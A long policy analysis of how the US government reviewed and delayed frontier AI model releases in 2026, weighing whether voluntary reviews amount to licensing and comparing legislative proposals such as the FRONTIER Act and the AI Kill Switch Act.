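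How far these models trailed the restricted American ones depends on the test. In April DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Kimi K3 came closer in July, but independent testers still ranked it below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview on at least one measure of hacking ability. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software weaknesses. Anthropic had reported 83 percent for Mythos Preview 129 days earlier. The two companies may have run the test differently, so the scores show rough parity at most.

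Writing working attacks is harder, and GLM-5.3 was well behind at it. It scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4 percent, but GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent three weeks later, perhaps partly because it had memorised some of the flaws. On 19 November, more than five months after Fable 5's launch, Zvi wrote that there was still no open model in Fable's class in overall ability.

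David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called Kimi K3's progress worrying and warned that too much bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead, according to Reporter.gr. His argument is stronger for longer reviews. If the lead is about 129 days, a 13-day preview like GPT-5.6's uses up a tenth of it. The 90-day window in the draft order that Trump refused to sign would have used up 70 percent.

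### What the length of a delay shows

OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019, and no government had asked it to wait. The White House asked for a preview of GPT-5.6, and the general release followed 13 days after that preview. The delay OpenAI chose was about 20 times as long as the one the government requested.

| Model | What the days measure | Days | Who chose the delay, on the public evidence |
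|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Announcement to full release | 264 | OpenAI |
| Fable 5 | Shutdown to return | 19 | Commerce Department, by order |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Preview to general availability | 15 | Alibaba |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosted launch to published weights | 14 | Z.ai |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview to general availability | 13 | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | First partners to general availability | 13 | Google |
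| GPT-6 Astra | First partners to general availability | 5 | OpenAI |

The delays to Argon and GPT-5.6 were exactly the same length, although the White House is known to have requested only one of them. Who controlled a delay depends on whether the company could have ended it alone. OpenAI could have published the full GPT-2 on any day in 2019, but in July 2026 it waited for government testers to finish.

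Even for GPT-5.6, the government may not have caused the whole 13-day wait. Its request delayed the full launch by 13 days if OpenAI would otherwise have launched to everyone on 26 June, but by only eight if OpenAI would have run a five-day preview anyway, as it later did with Astra. OpenAI's preferred schedule is not public.

Measuring the delay from the announcement also misses anything that happened before it. Officials had been looking at GPT-5.6 for about a month when the preview began. A delay of zero doesn't mean that a company was free of government involvement, either. Anthropic released Fable 5 to all its customers on the first day and had to withdraw it on the fourth.

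The length of a delay is more useful for judging how much is lost by waiting, if we account for how fast the field is moving. Google was releasing a new Flash model every three weeks that summer, so a 13-day delay was more than half a product cycle. Meta launched five flagship models in 187 days. A 264-day wait like GPT-2's would have delayed the first Muse Spark's public release until 28 December, more than two months after Muse Wonder came out.

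### Capability, company or country

Officials went beyond testing only in launches of American hosted models with advanced hacking skills. They also cited these skills as the reason for the limits on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5 also fits the pattern if its hacking skills were weaker than Fable 5's, but a close score on a coding test cannot establish that.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest evidence that capability alone does not determine whether governments get involved in a launch. According to Transformer, UK AISI rated it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks when it came out in April. Officials are not known to have objected to its public release, though they opposed a wider rollout of Mythos Preview that same month. By June officials were asking OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so part of the difference in treatment may be that the government became more cautious.

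Which company made the model may also have mattered. Three of the four launches above the testing level were Anthropic's and the fourth was OpenAI's. None of the 11 launches by Google, Meta and xAI is known to have gone above that level. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had the models that were best at hacking for most of the year, so these counts don't show whether the difference came from the companies' relations with the government or from their models' abilities.

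Argon is a partial test because it came from a third company. Google said Argon could find, confirm and repair critical software flaws without human help, and the model matched GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Officials are not known to have asked for changes to either launch, but both models went to selected defenders first, so the government had less to ask for.

The developer's country explains the Chinese cases better than the model's capability does. GLM-5.3's reported CyberGym score was about the same as that of a model whose wider rollout the White House had opposed, yet Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. Open weights could also explain these cases, because all four Chinese models in the count were open-weight or due to become so. But the US government would have little control even over a hosted Chinese model with similar skills, though it might be able to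 restrict the model's use in the United States.

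## Whether a voluntary review works as a licence

Critics began calling the American system a licensing regime in June, while officials insisted that it was voluntary. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government had turned existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan). Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI and now a critic, said an "informal" regime without consistent rules had existed since Mythos.

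A licence normally bars anyone without one from an activity and lets anyone who has one continue until the authority revokes it by a set procedure. Critics who compare the review to a licence mostly have the first effect in mind, but the second matters just as much to a company planning a launch.

### The case that it does

The argument has four steps:

1. The government can stop a release by using export controls.
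2. It has already done so once, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
3. Companies know this, and they depend on officials' goodwill in other ways too.
4. A request before a launch is therefore a condition of launching, whatever officials call it.

Export law gives the government real power, but less than the argument suggests, because it restricts only transfers to foreigners. Anthropic had not checked its customers' legal status, but a company that had could have kept serving its American customers. It would still have lost its foreign market, and its foreign employees could not have worked on the model, so most companies would take the threat seriously.

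A single order is weak evidence of a general rule. This one came after government testers had examined the model and Anthropic had launched it, which weakens the claim that a company needs permission to launch. The order also shows that taking part in the tests gave Anthropic none of the protection a licence would have.

Companies know about the power. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, reminded them of it before Congress in July, and the government is also a large customer. But not all of them act as if they need its approval. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 sixteen days after the press reported that officials wanted the company to submit its models, and no penalty is known to have followed. That model was months behind the best ones, though, so officials had little reason to penalize Meta as a warning to others.

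The last step is the hardest to test, because no company is publicly known to have refused a request before a launch. The other requests on record give some idea of what might happen if one did.

| What officials asked for | What the company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| No wider rollout of Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic publicly added nobody for almost five weeks | It added about 150 organisations in June, after working with officials |
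| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Anthropic refused | The Commerce Department issued an order the same day |
| A small preview of GPT-5.6 (June) | OpenAI agreed | General release 13 days later |
| No new models for UK AISI before American tests (reported in September) | Anthropic appears to have complied | The administration reversed its position in October |
| A pause in cryptography research (reported in December) | Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their findings but announced no pause | Nothing is known yet |

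The one clear refusal led to an order within hours. That is good evidence that a request carries weight when officials already believe a hosted American model is dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about an ordinary launch, in which officials may not ask for anything.

### The case that it does not

Trump's June order rules out compulsory licensing under the framework. According to Reporter.gr, a White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve or reject releases, that all cooperation is voluntary, and that companies decide when and how widely to release a model.

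The review of GPT-6 Astra supports this view. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had not asked for any changes. The Next Web pointed out that this was less reassuring than it sounded, because officials had no approval to give or withhold. It concluded that nobody had cleared the model in the United States or Europe.

The Next Web is right about the law, and customers should not treat a completed review as a safety certificate. But the licensing argument depends on what happens to a company that refuses a review, and OpenAI's case doesn't show that because it agreed to one. The official's statement is also hard to reconcile with Altman's June memo about customer-by-customer approval.

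CNBC also reported that the Gold Eagle programme could give the White House a decisive say over which companies get early access to the most advanced models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak might then need official approval for their partners. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

On balance, the request to OpenAI in June worked much like a licence for one family of models. Altman had seen what happened to Anthropic, and he waited for officials to finish their review. Most other launches show no sign of having depended on a review. For companies whose models attract official attention, the arrangement is in one way worse than a licence, because OpenAI has no document that entitles it to keep selling Astra, and the Commerce Department could try to restrict the model at any time.

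### What a company could challenge in court

American lawyers call informal pressure by officials "jawboning". The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it mentioned possible prosecution in its letters, and a police officer visited distributors afterwards to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship even though the distributors were formally free to ignore the letters.

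In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. Officials may persuade a company but may not coerce it into suppressing speech. Courts distinguish the two by looking at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

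OpenAI could have made part of that case in June, because the order against Anthropic had shown Lutnick's power over a developer. But nobody has reported an explicit threat, and OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. OpenAI would also have had to show that releasing a model is speech. Courts disagreed about that even for encryption source code, which people can read, and users of a hosted model never see its code.

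Customers would find it even harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social-media users complained that officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court rejected the case because the users had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them in future. A business that waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 would have a similar problem, since OpenAI might have held a preview anyway.

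The usual way to challenge a federal agency is under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. It generally applies only to final decisions with legal consequences, and a request has none. Export-control orders do have legal consequences, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from ordinary review. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under that law. The federal appeals court in Washington considered the argument but required a clear violation of a specific statutory command, and the company lost its bid for an injunction.

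A company in Anthropic's position would therefore rely mainly on the Constitution. It could argue that officials were punishing it for its views, which is how Anthropic won one of its cases against the Pentagon, or that they gave it no fair chance to respond. Even a strong case might be decided too late to matter, since Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. Suing Lutnick would also have made it harder to negotiate with him.

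Legal scholars disagree about whether informal pressure is always bad. Tim Wu argued in *Agency Threats* (2011) that a threat can work better than a formal rule when an industry is changing quickly, because a regulator that knows little can act without locking a mistake into law for years. Jerry Brito replied in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) that threats let agencies avoid public comment and the courts. Frontier AI in June 2026 was close to the situation Wu had in mind. But his defence gets weaker the longer officials rely on requests, because they have had more time to write rules.

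### Delay and China

In the best-known objection to the restrictions, David Sacks wrote on X that Trump had chosen a year earlier to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* describes the underlying concern that the restrictions could slow American companies but not their Chinese rivals. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said that progress had come from American laboratories constantly overtaking one another.

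The best reason to share this concern is that restricting a model does little good if attackers can use an equivalent one. Axios cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. But that result depends heavily on the test, as GLM-5.3's uneven hacking scores showed in August.

The harm from waiting also depends on what a company may do in the meantime. Suppose every American model reached the public 30 days late while its developer kept using it to build the next one. Customers would always be 30 days behind, but the gap would not grow with each launch. If the review also kept the company's own staff from using the model, each delay could push back the next model, and the losses would add up. Whether the framework's limits on employees' access apply to company staff therefore matters more than the 30-day delay, but this is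 still unclear.

Investors evidently did not regard the government's ability to restrict Anthropic's models, or a six-week delay to its next one, as ruinous, though they were worried in June. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios then that the restrictions were "hugely bearish", and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said this was how to crash the American AI market. The market did not crash, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, although one day's share price has many possible causes.

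### Time for defenders

Security officials want American systems protected before a model with strong hacking skills spreads. *Check Before Launch*, a proposal from the centrist think tank Third Way, would make this a permanent rule by giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access to each new model. Its supporters can point to the thousands of serious flaws that Glasswing's members found before the public had a comparable model.

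But flaws found during a preview still have to be patched, and maintainers of open-source software were slow to patch the bugs that Anthropic reported to them in the spring. A two-week preview would therefore leave most such bugs open, and defenders who are not on the list get no head start. The delay to GPT-5.6 is better evidence of a different benefit, which is time to fix the weaknesses that UK AISI had found in the model's safeguards.

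Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that the government has to do this testing itself. He said in November that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point about clearances is fair, but CAISI has hardly more capacity than the private testers because its budget is small.

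### Secrecy and unequal treatment

Some critics accept that the government should be involved but object to how it makes decisions. With no published criteria, officials could favour one company over another, and the loser could not appeal. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

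The best reply is that publishing the tests makes cheating easier. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that laboratories could "game" the benchmarks a regulator relied on. As with the unpublished framework, this is a reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the rules.

### Proposals to replace requests with law

Several proposals would do so, but they differ on whether anyone should be able to stop a release. The table also includes two California measures, one in force and one that the governor vetoed.

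| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | Government tests, which lead only to recommendations | None needed, as there is no power to block |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The commerce secretary | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A fast hearing, then the federal courts in Washington |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, in effect | Its own review of hacking and weapons abilities | None reported |
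| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department, after an incident | An incident involving the system | None reported |
| California's SB 53, in force | Nobody | Companies' own published reports | None needed |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | A court, at the attorney general's request | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | The ordinary courts |
| Amodei's principles | The government, possibly through CAISSI | Independent assessment of the risk | A defined process, with the details still open |

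In June, OpenAI proposed requiring the most capable models to undergo testing by the Commerce Department's office before public release. The office would recommend fixes but could not "approve or block deployments", according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). A developer could release its model if the testers missed their deadline. The main penalty for skipping the test would be commercial, since OpenAI wants federal agencies to avoid models that have not passed a recognised evaluation.

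This would leave the decision with the company while giving officials reliable information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would be only as strong as the office's capacity to keep up with every launch. If the office had too few staff to finish a review in time, developers could wait out the deadline. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by CSO Online, said the plan would make developers "more legible", but not necessarily more answerable.

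Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's reporting order. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

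The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two kinds of order. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, unless the secretary makes a new finding. For either order, the secretary must explain the basis and the conditions for lifting it. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and at a hearing the secretary would have to justify the order.

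In the dispute over Fable 5, this would have required Lutnick to give reasons and set out what Anthropic had to do. He would also have needed evidence of a serious danger, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's argument that weaker models could find the same flaws might not have settled the matter, because the definition excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", and a rival's chatbot would not count as such a source. Anthropic could still have argued that the help was already publicly available, or that the flaws were already known.

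The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter cited a different ground, the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future secretary could try to avoid the hearing by citing the same danger.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wanted the government to have more tools to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Such tools would address slower dangers, but they would also bring the system closer to continuous government supervision.

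Trahan is now rewriting the bill. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November she released an outline that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version also expands incident reporting and adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of these reported changes concerns the emergency power, and Obernolte had not agreed to them.

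**The American AI Security Act.** Gottheimer's bill with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, comes closest to a licence. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. They could generally launch only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could launch anyway if the government missed its deadline, which is the opposite of the default for drugs. If Larch, the hypothetical company, submitted its model on 4 January 2027 and the NSA did not finish, Larch could launch after 5 March at the latest.

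The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, deals with emergencies after release. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report incidents within 15 days. The Homeland Security Department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

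Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover a system only if its training cost over $100 million and its operator had earned at least $500 million from it the year before, and that incidents during structured testing would not count. The bill might not have covered the two biggest events of the summer, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the government acted, and the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of an unreleased model.

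California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek fines, but the law gives no official the power to approve a release. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Trahan's new outline would leave California free to demand more disclosure than Congress does.

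In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted the government to be able to block a release based on compulsory testing for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He would let private organisations do the testing if officials authorised and inspected them.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed extending the blocking power to training and to companies' internal use of their models. Johnson reported that Amodei suggested a new law could let CAISSI decide when a pause was warranted. Amodei wanted a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, but he did not say what evidence CAISSI would need or which court would hear an appeal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier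 Essay*, agreed with him that states should be free to pass stronger rules and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they follow the law.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supported a government power to block models but doubted that any process could avoid disputed judgements, because the science of measuring models' risks is too immature. He preferred a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could check such a limit without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is, but it would also slow harmless research. Lifland was also unimpressed by Anthropic's own six-week delay, which he forecast would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Johnson described it as a delay to a release, but Lifland and the Associated Press describe it as a delay to pretraining, the first stage of building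 a model.

### What Congress could pass

Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), both parties are interested in rules for frontier models, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need up to four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.
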